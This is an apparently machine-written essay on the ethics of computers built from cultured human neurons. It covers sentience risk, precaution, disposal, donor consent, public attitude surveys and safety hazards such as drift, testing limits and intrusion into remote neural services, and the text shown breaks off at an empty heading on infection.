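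Birch wants informed, inclusive bodies such as citizens' panels to decide what is proportionate. Adenitire, a legal scholar commenting on Birch's work on animals, worries that seeking agreement between very different moral outlooks will produce a lowest-common-denominator standard. The risk is smaller when deciding what counts as a candidate, since a single credible theory is enough. It is real at the next stage, when a panel could agree that a culture might suffer and still settle for very weak protection.

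### Refusing to build anything that might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on creating artificial systems that might have morally relevant experiences. For neural cultures used as computers, one can state the case like this:

1. Suffering is bad for whatever undergoes it.
2. A system built as a tool cannot refuse its work, and its owner has reason to keep it running whether or not it suffers.
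3. Nobody can reliably tell when such a system has become able to suffer.
4. So people should not build systems that might be able to suffer in order to use them as tools.

*Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* brings into the debate the Kantian idea that it is wrong to treat humanity merely as a means. Koplin and Savulescu reply that absolute prohibitions of this kind usually protect persons, who have capacities such as rationality, autonomy or a developed sense of self, all of which a conscious organoid could lack.

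Laboratories already use mice, which are certainly sentient, and bees, which may be. Ishida and colleagues raise a second objection, that anyone who accepts this cannot consistently forbid research on a brain organoid just because it might be sentient. Opponents of animal experiments can agree and reject both kinds of research. Others could accept harmful animal research only when there is no alternative, and apply the same rule to neural cultures. This narrower ban would allow a potentially sentient culture in some medical research but not as a substitute for an ordinary processor, and it seems much easier to defend.

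Kagan and colleagues, in their 2023 review, oppose "obstructive precautionary measures," arguing that only further development will show which measurements track morally important features. They prefer to anticipate problems and consult the public as the technology develops. They are probably right that some experiments are necessary to learn what to look for, but that is a reason to run well-designed experiments on small numbers of cultures, not to install thousands before anyone knows what to measure.

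### Critics who deny that sentience settles the matter

In all these arguments, a culture's moral status depends on whether it can feel good or bad. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that philosophers disagree even about whether consciousness is enough for moral status. Some philosophers think consciousness is valuable in itself. Others, such as Joshua Shepherd, think it matters because of the good and bad experiences it makes possible. On his view, a culture that had only a faint experience of each pulse, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would have no moral status.

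Another proposal replaces feeling as the criterion with the ability to use information in planning and decisions. Ishida and colleagues doubt that organoids will have this ability soon, but they advise particular caution when researchers connect organoids to computers. A standard low enough to include present cultures would also include a small deep Q-network (DQN), a type of reinforcement-learning model.

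Relational views base a thing's moral worth on its relationships with others. Ishida and colleagues find such views in some Indigenous and Eastern traditions, and compare them with the legal rights of corporations, which do not depend on any capacity to feel. They also mention Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people callous towards one another. On these views, it could be wrong to treat a culture with contempt even if it feels nothing. But relational reasons for protecting a culture are weakest when it sits in a distant rack and its users never see it. Such cultures would most need protection if they could suffer, so relational views can supplement a concern with sentience but cannot adequately replace it.

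*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (2024) reports that some people believe brain organoids should never receive a higher moral status. If this view includes organoids that can feel pain, its defenders need to explain why the same pain would matter morally in a mouse.

### The argument of "Playing Brains"

Milford and colleagues based their criticism of the Pong experiment on the free energy principle, which the experimenters themselves accept. Their argument in "Playing Brains" is roughly this:

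1. The culture learns by reducing the errors in its predictions.
2. According to Mark Solms, sufficiently complex systems feel rising uncertainty as unpleasure and falling uncertainty as pleasure.
3. So a more complex culture trained in the same way might feel unpleasure when its predictions fail.
4. Unpleasure matters morally, whatever one thinks about the value of consciousness in general.
5. So researchers should restrict such work until they understand the risk.

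Friston helped to develop Solms's theory, but the Pong paper relies only on the first premise. The free energy principle was not originally a theory of consciousness, and one can believe that a culture reduces surprise without believing that it consciously experiences surprise. Milford and colleagues themselves say that not all predictive processes are conscious.

The cerebellum, at the back of the human brain, looks like a counterexample. It seems to predict the sensory results of a person's movements and register errors in those predictions, yet Birch cites strong evidence that it plays no part in generating conscious experience. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. Large numbers of neurons can therefore process prediction errors without producing any feeling.

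Solms's own theory raises a further problem. Birch places him among the theorists who give the midbrain the central role in sentience, and says they have no grounds for attributing sentience to cortical tissue on its own. On that view, the larger cultures that worry Milford and colleagues would be no better candidates for sentience than smaller ones if they contained only cortical neurons. Someone who shares their worry could reply that another structure might do the midbrain's job, but the worry should then be about building that structure, which training alone would not produce.

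Milford and colleagues also treat learning as a sign of development, because the cultures' firing became more organised as they played. The improvement did not reliably carry over to the next session, so it is weak evidence that training caused a lasting increase in the cultures' complexity.

"Playing Brains" therefore warns people who accept Solms's theory and plan to add something that functions as a midbrain. It gives little reason to think that playing Pong created a capacity to suffer.

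### Whether random pulses are a punishment

Psychologists can call a consequence a punishment if it makes the preceding behaviour less common, whether or not it hurts. The random pulses after a missed ball may be a punishment in this sense, but that is uncertain without a yoked control. They would be a punishment in the everyday sense only if they were unpleasant for the culture.

The main reason to suspect that neural cultures mind random pulses is that they change in ways that reduce the number they receive. But a deep Q-network (DQN), a type of reinforcement learning software, also learns to avoid losses, and few people think it minds losing.

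Koplin and Savulescu note that the brain has no pain receptors, though the membranes around it do. A layer of brain cells is therefore unlikely to feel ordinary pain from an injury. The lack of receptors does not rule out suffering, however. Birch gives the example of phantom pain, in which the brain's pain mechanisms become active without any physical stimulus. An organoid that grew similar pathways might activate them unpredictably. But phantom pain occurs in a brain that already has those pathways, and nobody has found them in a flat cortical culture.

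If unpredictability itself feels bad, it might be kinder to keep a culture playing than to leave it alone, because in the Pong study the cultures' own firing was less predictable at rest than during play. Koplin and Savulescu list sensory deprivation as a way an organoid might suffer. Milford and colleagues could answer that only failed predictions about input count, and that a resting culture receives no input to predict. There is currently no way to settle this. Browning and Veit (2023), in *The welfare of brain organoids*, ask what would be good or bad for an organoid and find very little data.

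There is little reason so far to think that the pulses hurt. A cautious experimenter could still check whether weaker or shorter feedback works equally well, since this would take almost no extra effort.

### Limits on size and training, and when to stop

Milford and colleagues want limits on the number and type of neurons, how the cultures are used and how long experiments last. A cap on numbers would be easy to enforce but hard to justify. A bee has about a million neurons, as many as some of the Pong cultures, and Birch counts bees as sentience candidates. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but apparently generates no experience. Limits on type make more sense, such as keeping brainstem tissue and pain pathways out of cultures meant for computing. Koplin and Savulescu even suggest using gene editing to prevent organoids from having unpleasant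 experiences that the research does not need.

Limits on training neural cultures would affect computing more than other uses, because computing depends on training the cells. Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum (2025), in *Organoid Ethical Typology*, think that any potential for sentience will probably depend partly on inputs from and outputs to an environment, and that plans to build computers from organoids add to the concern. On this view, having a mature culture play Pong for a few hours seems a minor worry. It would be more reasonable to require a review before anyone raises tissue in a closed loop from early in its growth.

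Stopping rules need a clear trigger, but the 20-week line can be read in two ways. Koplin and Savulescu mean the structure of the brain, which a flat layer of neurons never acquires. If the maturity of individual cells is what counts, many cultures may cross the line before their first experiment, since Milford and colleagues cite evidence that cortical neurons resemble those of a fetus at 19 to 24 weeks after only two and a half months in culture. The line may also be too late. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, proposes treating human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, at around 13 weeks.

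McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, argues that researchers might have to create organoids that suffer to find out where consciousness begins, but if they avoid finding out, they may cause suffering without knowing it. Researchers could make this dilemma less severe by choosing a sign that should appear well before that boundary, such as the first regular cycles of arousal, and pausing for an outside review when they see it, though this would sometimes stop harmless work. Birch recommends that regulation of artificial intelligence run ahead of the risks posed by current technology. The same approach suits a field in which a company could put a new type of tissue into a hundred machines at once.

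### Disposal

Cells in a CL1 last six months at most, so a centre with 120 units in constant use would discard at least 240 cultures a year. In *Human Brain Organoids*, Lavazza and Reichlin (2023) treat destroying organoids as a possible moral concern, along with growing and transplanting them.

Koplin and Savulescu explain that killing is a separate issue from causing pain, because even a painless death can harm a self-aware being that has hopes for its future. No one has evidence that a neural culture has hopes. Some philosophers would add that death also harms simpler sentient beings by depriving them of pleasant experiences. But a culture will soon die whatever its owner does, and nobody knows whether its remaining weeks would contain anything pleasant, so keeping it alive longer is not obviously kinder.

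For present cultures, ordinary laboratory disposal seems acceptable. If a type of culture became a sentience candidate, how it died would matter more than when. Koplin and Savulescu recommend anaesthetic before experiments that might cause pain, and laboratories could take the same step before disposal with little effort or expense. They should decide on this in advance, because if a stopping rule ends an experiment, someone still has to look after or destroy a possibly sentient culture.

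### Whether it matters that the cells are human

Britain's Warnock Committee gave moral status to embryos more than 14 days old. Milford and colleagues, following the philosopher Andrea Lavazza, list three grounds for this: human origin, the potential to feel pain and the potential to become an individual human being. They think DishBrain arguably meets the first two. It certainly meets the first, but their case for the second depends on the theory that prediction errors are unpleasant, so it has the same weaknesses as the rest of their argument. Also, unlike a culture, an embryo will grow a brain that can feel pain if it develops normally.

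Human origin alone cannot be enough to give a neural culture moral status, or a human kidney organoid would have the same status. Human origin does not seem necessary either. *‘Consciousnessoids’* considers using primate tissue to avoid experimenting on human organoids that might be conscious, but notes that primate organoids could also feel pain or distress. If two cultures have the same capacity to suffer, the species of their cells is no reason to ignore one of them.

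The cells' human origin can still matter indirectly. Donors may care what happens to their cells, and *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research* (2026) raises the concern that joining human brain tissue to machines could endanger human dignity and blur the boundary between people and technology. That concern might be a reason to regulate what companies build and how they advertise it, but it does not show that the tissue itself has been wronged.

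### Medicine, animals and computing

The case for using neural cultures is strongest in medicine. Organoids have already helped researchers study autism, schizophrenia and the damage that the Zika virus does to developing brains. Kagan and colleagues argue that cultures in a closed loop could also show how well neurons process information, as a healthy nervous system must. Most cell tests measure only chemical markers or electrical activity, and a drug might impair a culture's performance at a task even when those measurements look normal. So far, cultures' improvements at such tasks have been small and variable, which would make modest drug effects hard to detect. Most stem cell lines also come from people of European ancestry, so the results might not apply to everyone.

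Kagan and colleagues also hope to replace some animal experiments. They appeal to the "subsidiarity principle", according to which researchers should run a test on whatever has the lowest moral status. This is a good argument if the animal experiment does not take place. Birch points out that regulators around the world aim to replace, reduce and refine animal experiments, yet the number of animals used has risen drastically over fifty years. A new method can add to the total amount of research. Gaillard and colleagues also warn against hype, since someone must first show that the new models are safe and effective and then persuade regulators to change their practice.

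This justification does not extend to computing. The subsidiarity principle counts against using cultures as computers, because an ordinary chip can do everything they have so far done in that role, and most people would give the chip a lower moral status than potentially sentient tissue. The benefit specific to computing would be lower energy use. Kagan and colleagues compare the 20 watts of a human brain with the 9.9 million watts of Fujitsu's K supercomputer, and point to the harm done by climate change. But the 20-watt figure is for a human brain, not a CL1, which almost certainly used far more energy in the navigation task than software would have. If future cultures saved a great deal of energy on useful work, the case for computing with them would be stronger. Until then, companies have a much better argument for renting the same machines to medical researchers.

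### The same small chance in two projects

Suppose a certain type of culture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sentient. The number is invented, and Birch accepts that ethical review boards could weigh such risks only in broad terms. A drug study uses 40 of these cultures for 30 days each, in place of 40 mice. A data centre runs 5,000 units all year and replaces the cells every six months.

| | Drug study | Data centre |
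|---|---|---|
| Cultures used in a year | 40 | 10,000 |
| Total time in use | 1,200 culture-days | 1,825,000 culture-days |
| Expected number of sentient cultures | 0.004 | 1 |
| Expected time in use by sentient cultures | 0.12 days | 182.5 days |
| Number affected if this type is sentient | 40 | 10,000 |
| Alternative | 40 mice | Ordinary computers |

The drug study is easy to defend, provided the laboratory doesn't use the mice anyway. The mice would spend 1,200 days in the experiment and are almost certainly sentient, so replacing them with cultures cuts the expected time spent sentient by a factor of 10,000. Even if a sentient culture suffered a hundred times as intensely as a mouse, the expected suffering would be a hundredth of the mice's.

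The data centre involves about 1,500 times as much use, but its size alone does not make it disproportionate. If it ran 1,500 drug studies that each replaced 40 mice, the balance between harm and benefit would be the same as in one study. Ishida and colleagues ask whether an objective is important, whether the means suit it, whether a better option exists and whether the means are excessive. A data centre doing routine computing would fail the third test, even if its objective were important, because its customers could use ordinary computers.

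Size matters in another way, because the cultures are all of one type. If each had its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being sentient, the probability that at least one of the 10,000 was sentient would be:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In this example, though, the uncertainty is about the type of tissue. There is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that no culture feels anything and a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them do. The expected number of cultures that feel something is one in either case, but this one carries a small risk of a very large wrong, which could continue for years because nobody would notice it. Anyone who thinks policy should guard especially against disasters has an extra reason to worry about the data centre.

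The data centre can also afford better precautions. A $500,000 investigation into whether this type of culture shows signs of sentience would cost $12,500 per culture in the drug study, which would probably be enough to stop the study. In the data centre, it would cost $50 per culture in the first year. It would therefore be fair to make large operators pay for such investigations and publish the results, which smaller laboratories could then use. Birch similarly proposes that companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience should have to sign up to a code of good practice to get a licence and, where no code exists, help pay for writing one.

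## What cell donors and the public think, and what donors agree to

Every human neural culture is grown from blood or skin cells that someone donated. Since about 2020, researchers have asked patients, donors and the general public what they think of brain organoids. Most of the questions have been about medicine, so the results are only a rough guide to what people would think of a computer like the CL1.

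### Interviews with patients and donors

For *Breeding brains?*, Haselager, Boers and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 patients and lay people in the Netherlands. The interviewees worried most that organoids might become conscious or that someone might misuse them. They supported using organoids, provided that donors were properly informed and governance was good.

*Patients' perspectives on the derivation and use of organoids* (Bollinger, May and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 60 patients, or parents of patients, at a large academic medical centre in the United States. All of them supported making and using organoids, but many saw brain organoids as different because they associated the brain with being a person. The interviewers asked about treating neurological disease, choosing psychiatric drugs, studying infections, repairing stroke damage, and general research. One man accepted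 joining several organoids together for medical reasons but objected to "experimenting for the sake of experimenting for profit's sake". The interviewers didn't ask him about neural computers that play games, but he might object to those too.

De Groot, van Daal and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on commercial use in *The ethics and economics of organoid commercialization*. They held four focus groups in the Netherlands with 19 potential donors, nine of whom discussed brain organoids. The study used two scenarios about developing drugs. In one, a university and a company worked together on organoids from a public biobank (a store of donated samples). In the other, a company bought organoids from a commercial biobank and worked alone.

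Participants thought companies were necessary and entitled to some profit. They feared excessive profits, though they struggled to say how much was excessive, and they trusted universities and ethics committees to keep companies in check. People might therefore trust the rack of CL1s at the National University of Singapore more than a data centre run by a company alone. Participants with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease seemed readier to accept the drawbacks of commercial involvement because they urgently wanted better drugs, a reason that would not apply to a computer that does nothing for patients.

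### Surveys in Japan and the United States

On 8 December 2022, two months after *Neuron* published the Pong experiment, researchers at Hiroshima University surveyed 326 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Ninety-one per cent had never heard of brain organoids, so the researchers first gave them a short introduction. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* (Sawai, Koike and Kataoka, 2026) reports that between 94 and 97 per cent agreed with using organoids to understand the brain and with each of three other uses, which concerned disease, treatments and drugs.

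Ninety-five per cent of respondents were also very or somewhat concerned about unanticipated risks, 84 per cent about commercialisation, 75 per cent about consciousness and 28 per cent about researchers "playing God". The wording on commercialisation was only that organoids "could be commercialized", so it did not distinguish between selling a drug test and selling a computer. Sawai and colleagues say future studies need to examine attitudes to neurons joined to machines.

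Far fewer people were ready to donate. Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025), in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, asked the same respondents whether they would give cells for this research. 12 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 64 per cent said it would depend on the purpose of the study. When the researchers listed purposes, 68 per cent would donate to help develop treatments, but only 42 per cent would donate to improve understanding of the brain. The sample had too many graduates and people in their forties to represent Japan, but the gap between approving of the research and being willing to donate cells is still large enough to matter.

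*U.S. public attitudes about human brain organoids* (Cate, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that came closer to the subject of computing, conducted online with 2,030 US adults in September 2025. Participants first read a short text about brain organoids, transplants into mice, and the hope of treating autism, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. It ended with the statement that scientists were also researching how to link organoids to computers "to make the computers faster and more energy efficient".

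| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I support research that involves human brain organoids | 58.7% | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| I support industry funding for this research | 50.8% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| I support federal funding for this research | 48.5% | 22.2% | 29.3% |
| It is wrong to create them, regardless of the potential benefits | 31.1% | 27.0% | 41.9% |
| Using them will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 43.1% | 26.8% | 30.1% |
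| Using them will have harmful unintended consequences | 50.6% | 31.5% | 17.9% |

Support for the research was higher among Democrats (72.7 per cent) than among Republicans (44.5 per cent). About 45 per cent of all respondents thought it unimportant to involve large technology companies in the future of organoids, compared with about 10 per cent for industry scientists.

None of these questions separated computing from medicine. Someone who agreed with the first statement may have been thinking of Alzheimer's disease and might dislike the idea of a neural computer. The text also mentioned only the hoped-for advantages of such computers, and no measurement yet supports the energy advantage. A better survey would describe only medical uses to a randomly chosen half of the sample and only commercial computing to the other half. With about 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than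 four or five percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why opinion cannot show whether a culture feels

*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, a review of 13 attitude studies by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, finds broad but qualified support for organoid research. Two of the studies use the same Japanese survey, so the review covers 12 separate samples. It concludes that ethicists have concentrated on consciousness, while the public and donors often care more about consent, commercialisation and misuse. A company that wants public trust could therefore publish its consent terms and accept outside oversight now, without waiting for a theory of consciousness.

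Although 75 per cent of Japanese respondents were concerned about consciousness, their concern is not evidence that organoids are conscious. Nearly all of them had first heard of organoids a few minutes earlier, and they had no observations that scientists lack. Many people also misunderstand organoids. Sawai and colleagues cite a US study by John Evans in which 38 per cent of participants believed that an organoid and its donor could share thoughts. Likewise, if most people came to believe that cultures feel nothing, their belief would not be evidence that cultures feel nothing.

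Misunderstanding does not explain all the concern, however. In Japan, people who scored higher on a comprehension test were slightly more worried about consciousness. The correlation was 0.176, so test scores accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in worry.

Surveys are more useful for learning how people think a culture should be treated if it could feel, but the results are hard to reconcile. In one experiment with 357 English speakers, moral judgments depended on whether an imagined organoid could feel pain or see. Evans found that people's support for research did not depend on the level of consciousness they assumed. Inarimori and colleagues note that about a quarter of the participants in the first study failed comprehension checks and were excluded.

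### How one sample becomes a lasting supply

A donor gives blood or skin only once, but the iPSCs that technicians make from it keep dividing as long as they have nutrients and room. Biologists call such a population a cell line. Technicians can freeze some of the cells, thaw them years later, grow more and freeze those too, so a line can outlast both the donor and the laboratory that made it.

Ten doublings turn a million stem cells into about a billion. If each became one neuron and none died, that would be enough for roughly 5,000 chips with 200,000 neurons each. Real yields are lower, but technicians can repeat the process from another frozen tube.

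Cell lines also pass from one organization to another. A clinic may collect the sample, a biobank may store and distribute the line, and a company may buy it and rent out the neurons over the internet. The person deciding what the neurons do could then be a programmer who has never seen the consent form.

### Specific, broad and renewed consent

With specific consent, donors agree to one described project, and researchers have to ask again before using the cells for something else. With broad consent, donors agree to a wide range of future research and leave the choice of projects to others. Dynamic consent lets donors follow how their cells are used and change their preferences over time, often through a website or app. Some ethicists propose "consent for governance", in which donors approve the rules and the oversight body instead of individual projects.

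Kataoka and colleagues told their Japanese respondents that researchers at some institutions decide how to use donated cells, and might make brain organoids from them. They asked whether people would donate to such an institution. Fifteen per cent said yes, 36 per cent said no, 37 per cent said it depended and 13 per cent did not know. Of the 74 people who explained why they would not donate, 34 wanted to be told about the research, 22 disliked not knowing what would happen to their cells, and 19 did not want to leave the decision entirely to researchers.

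The result may have little to do with brains, because the survey had no comparison group that was asked about broad consent without mentioning organoids. In another Japanese survey, on biobanks in general, only 23.9 per cent preferred broad consent. Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend specific consent in Japan for now.

Other studies have found differing levels of support for broad consent. Ravn, Sørensen and colleagues (2023), in *Public perceptions and expectations*, held workshops with 51 people in Italy, Greece and Denmark, only seven of whom supported broad consent without restrictions. MacDuffie and colleagues interviewed 67 donors and parents of child donors in the United States, and all of them accepted broad consent for research with a medical purpose. These people had already agreed to donation once, so they were probably more favourable than the general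 public. Parents often wanted researchers to seek consent again from the children when they grew up. Seattle Children's, in its *Publication Q&A*, describes the interview study as the first published account of the views of people who had given samples for brain organoid research.

Broad consent exists mainly because a biobank may hold samples from thousands of people and supply hundreds of studies, which makes it impractical to ask every donor about each new study. A computing company has a much weaker case for broad consent because a few donors can supply all the neurons it needs, so it could explain the product to each of them in person.

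### Whether "biomedical research" covers a computer

Cortical Labs grows its neurons from cell lines that began with blood or skin from consenting adults. The BBC reported in 2025 that FinalSpark buys stem cells, made from human skin, from a clinic in Japan, and that the donors are anonymous. Whether these donors agreed to have their cells used for computing depends on the wording of their consent forms. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* raises the general question of how consent could adequately cover contributions to such new systems.

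Suppose a consent form permits "biomedical research". That covers testing an epilepsy drug on a culture. It probably also covers the 2022 Pong experiment, which was meant to find out how neurons process information, although the method might surprise a donor. Having the same cells play Doom to demonstrate a company's product is much harder to justify under the form, because the aim is no longer to learn about biology or health. The form would not cover steering a robot for a paying customer or answering customer service queries, since these uses are neither biomedical nor research.

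A clause allowing commercial use might let a company profit from a drug it developed with the cells but not use the cells for computing. Consent therefore has to cover both who may profit and how the cells may be used.

Nobody can foresee every use of a cell line, which is a good reason to allow some flexibility in research. But donors can reasonably care what others do with their cells, even if a use, such as playing Doom, never affects them. Kataoka and colleagues argue that donors' moral objections deserve respect even when they rest on a scientific mistake. A company can easily avoid the problem by recruiting new donors with a form that names commercial computing, games and robots as separate choices.

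Consent is harder to settle for older cell lines. Gaillard and colleagues point out that donors of existing material probably agreed before anyone considered growing organs in a dish, and suggest that people might tolerate uses of established lines that they would not accept for new samples. That compromise is reasonable for medical research, where replacing a well-studied line could make results harder to compare, but less convincing for computing, which rarely needs one particular person's cells. Cloud operators would also have to check each customer's project against the consent for the line, because the same culture could be used to test a drug one week and run a game the next.

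### Withdrawal and genetic privacy

Before technicians make a cell line, a donor who changes their mind can ask them to destroy the sample. Afterwards, copies of the line may be in freezers in several countries. Ishida and colleagues ask whether donors should be able to withdraw a cell line, or the organoids grown from it, but do not settle on a single answer. Gaillard and colleagues want donors to know beforehand that giving cells to a biobank may be irreversible.

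Partial withdrawal is fairly practical for neural computers. If a company stopped growing new neurons from a donor's line, the last working culture in a CL1 would die within about six months. The company would also need to destroy its frozen stocks of the line and ask other holders to do the same. It could not remove the donor's contribution from published results or from software trained on the culture's spikes.

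Each culture also contains the donor's genome, which anyone who has the cells can sequence. The sequence may reveal a risk of disease and gives information about the donor's relatives. De Groot and colleagues' participants feared that insurers might raise premiums or that police might use the data to solve crimes. They were especially uneasy about companies abroad, which might follow different laws.

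Remote users of a CL1 receive recordings of spikes, so they have much less access to genetic information than someone who handles the cells. The recordings cannot reveal the donor's memories, because the culture did not inherit the connections in the donor's brain. The recordings could still contain health information if neurons carrying a disease-related gene fire in a distinctive way. Ishida and colleagues recommend deciding during the consent process whether and how to tell donors about unexpected findings.

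The usual rule for reusing human tissue is "consent or anonymization", according to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*. Anonymization removes the link to the donor, which makes an organoid less useful in medicine because researchers can no longer connect it with the donor's health or report findings to the donor. A computing company would lose little without that link. But nobody could then ask the donor about a new use or act on a request to withdraw, and the DNA may still identify the person. It would be better if an independent biobank kept the donor's name under a code and the company never saw it.

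### Payment, ownership and the example of HeLa

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking her permission to use them in research. She died that year, but her cells kept multiplying. Laboratories around the world used the line, called HeLa, and companies sold it. Her family didn't learn about the line until the 1970s. In 2013, scientists published the HeLa genome without asking the family, which exposed genetic information about her living relatives. Her estate settled a lawsuit against the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2023.

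People who knowingly donate cells to make iPSCs are in a much better position than Lacks was. But in both cases, one person's cells can support a business for decades, and relatives who never agreed can lose some privacy.

Inarimori and colleagues found that donors disagree about payment. Some saw their cells as a gift, like donated blood, while others wanted research updates, cheaper medical care or money. At $300 a week, renting out one culture for its full six months would bring in about $7,800, and a single cell line could supply thousands of cultures. Most of that income pays for equipment and skilled work, and a company could usually replace one healthy donor with another, so a large royalty would be hard to justify. But the comparison with donated blood is weaker when the recipient is a paying computer user instead of a patient. A fair minimum would be to pay donors for their time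 and tell them plainly that others may profit.

*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* also raises the question of who would own a system built from donated cells and the technology of several institutions. With current machines, there is little reason to dispute ownership of the trained culture itself, because nobody can copy what it has learned and it will soon die. The cell line, recordings and software last much longer, so a contract between the donor, supplier, company and customer should say who controls each of them.

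## Safety hazards of bio-digital systems

Some hazards of neural computers have already appeared in experiments. Cultures change their responses over time, lose useful activity and sometimes get worse at a task during training. These problems have done little harm so far, mostly because nothing important depends on a culture giving the right answer. Other hazards, such as hacking, military misuse and loss of human control, have been inferred from how the machines work or from experience with other technologies.

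### Failures seen in experiments

Schottlender and colleagues say in their survey that a culture's performance often depends on its age, its past stimulation and the timing of the experiment. A decoder that reads the spikes correctly this week may misread them next month, even if the software has not changed.

A basic health check would miss some of these failures. In the Dresden digit study, accuracy fell when activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, even though the cells were firing strongly. Schottlender and colleagues conclude that high activity is not enough and that researchers need better ways to monitor the tissue.

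Feedback does not reliably correct a culture that performs badly. In the worst navigation recordings, the share of correct moves fell further below chance, though selecting the worst recordings may explain some of the decline. A controller that can get worse despite corrective feedback needs external monitoring to detect the problem.

The evidence that settings fail on new cultures is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found that their best settings also worked on other cultures, though they do not know how widely this holds. Choosing settings separately for each culture gave the highest scores, which suggests that sharing settings reduces performance somewhat. The team also changed its first electrode layout because neurons covered the chips unevenly.

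Nobody can say how common these failures are. According to the Dresden survey, researchers rarely report negative or unstable results, so published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often a system would fail in use. Cortical Labs could publish a record of how many cultures became unusable and why.

### Why nobody can roll a culture back

Engineers cannot inspect the connections in a living culture of neurons the way they can read every weight in an artificial neural network, and the usual ways of staining neurons to see their structure in detail kill them. Even in artificial networks, engineers often cannot explain what the weights do together.

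A programmer can restart software in a known state or restore an earlier version. With a culture, switching off the pulses does not undo any changes they have made to the connections between neurons. Zhou and colleagues left two minutes between trials and say that researchers still need to find out how long a culture takes to reset.

The US military research agency DARPA has already had to consider this problem for O-Circuit, its programme to build computers from living neurons and use them to steer drones. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026) includes a question about whether a team could substitute a backup, prepared and trained in the same way, if a trained culture deteriorates during a demonstration lasting several days. DARPA replied that it would decide case by case. Its caution makes sense because the backup would be a different network, despite its similar training.

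After a software failure, investigators can often run the same version again with the same inputs. They could not do this with a neuron culture, because it will have changed since the accident and may have died. Operators can keep complete logs of the pulses and recorded spikes, but investigators could not use them to determine what the same cells would have done with a different input.

### Testing before use in robots or medicine

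Suppose a safety inspector wants evidence that a neural controller makes a dangerous move less than once in a million moves. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The tester therefore needs 3 million moves without a failure. Thousands of identical copies of a program could share the work, but each culture would have to pass its own test. In the best settings of the navigation study, a move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds:

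- 3,000,000 × 6 seconds ≈ 208 days
- 3,000,000 × 12 seconds ≈ 417 days

A culture in a CL1 lasts six months at most, so it would die before the test ended. Faster tasks would shorten the test, but the formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Drift and learning both break that assumption, and learning is the main reason for using neurons.

Designers should therefore assume that the culture will sometimes give a bad command, and put ordinary software between it and the motors. The software could enforce a speed limit or keep a robot out of certain areas whatever the cells do. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) proposes a coordinating program, called an orchestrator, that can delay, change or stop exchanges between the cells and an AI model when the system reaches its operating limits. This works well for a wheeled robot that can safely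 stop. It would be harder for a drone in flight, or for the adaptive prosthetic limbs the paper mentions as a possible application, since a leg that shuts down could make its user fall.

In drug testing, the main danger is a wrong result. If a culture's responses change after a dose, the drug may have caused the change, or the cells may have changed on their own. Researchers can reduce this risk by randomly assigning cultures from the same batch to the drug or a harmless fluid, then testing both groups over the same period. This is much easier than certifying a robot controller, because an average over many cultures can be reliable even when no single culture is.

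### The advantage of being hard to copy

A thief could run as many copies of a stolen conventional AI model as the available computers allow, but would have only one copy of a stolen trained culture. The thief would need to keep the culture warm and fed, and would lose it within months. A culture also could not copy itself to other machines.

This protection covers only what the living cells have learned. A thief could still copy the decoder, the recordings and the training instructions, or grow more neurons from stolen stem cells. DARPA wants O-Circuit to produce a protocol for making a biological processor and "imprinting" it with a function. If such a protocol worked reliably, stealing it could be nearly as useful as copying a trained culture. The protocol would also make cultures easier to test and replace, so the technology would lose some of this safety benefit as it became more practical.

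### Remote access and harmful stimulation

The closest security research is about brain-computer interfaces for people. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, consider remote attack a greater risk than physical tampering and recommend minimizing network connections. A company that rents cultures over the internet can only partly follow that advice, because its customers need remote access.

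Attackers can also combine methods. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of neurotechnology security, gives the example of an attacker using a stolen credential to help forge the check that a device's built-in software is genuine. The review therefore recommends several layers of defence.

An intruder on a neural cloud service could kill cells, falsify a drug test or misdirect a robot, but could not injure a patient through an implant. Recovery might also be harder than with an ordinary server, because reinstalling the software would remove the attacker's program but not undo changes that its electrical pulses had made in the cells. After a serious intrusion, the safest course would probably be to discard the culture.

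A legitimate user could do similar damage by accident, because users choose the strength, frequency and duration of the pulses. The charge in each phase of a pulse is its current multiplied by its duration. The feedback in the Dresden study used 2.5 microamps for 160 microseconds, a charge of 0.4 billionths of a coulomb. The Danish organoid study used 100 microamps, which would carry 40 times as much charge over the same duration. The CL1 pulses in the navigation study had two opposite phases to keep charge from building up at the electrode, where it can damage metal and cells.

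An operator can easily block pulses above a fixed limit, but the total dose is harder to judge. In the Dresden study, each wrong answer triggered four seconds of pulses at 5 Hz, or 20 pulses. A session of 1,000 images with about half the answers wrong would deliver roughly 10,000 pulses. Nobody knows whether that many pulses would harm a culture, so operators should compare heavily used cultures with rested ones of the same age. If there were ever serious reason to think a type of culture could feel pain, the limits on stimulation would also have to protect the cells from users who wanted to hurt them.

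### Infection and contamination

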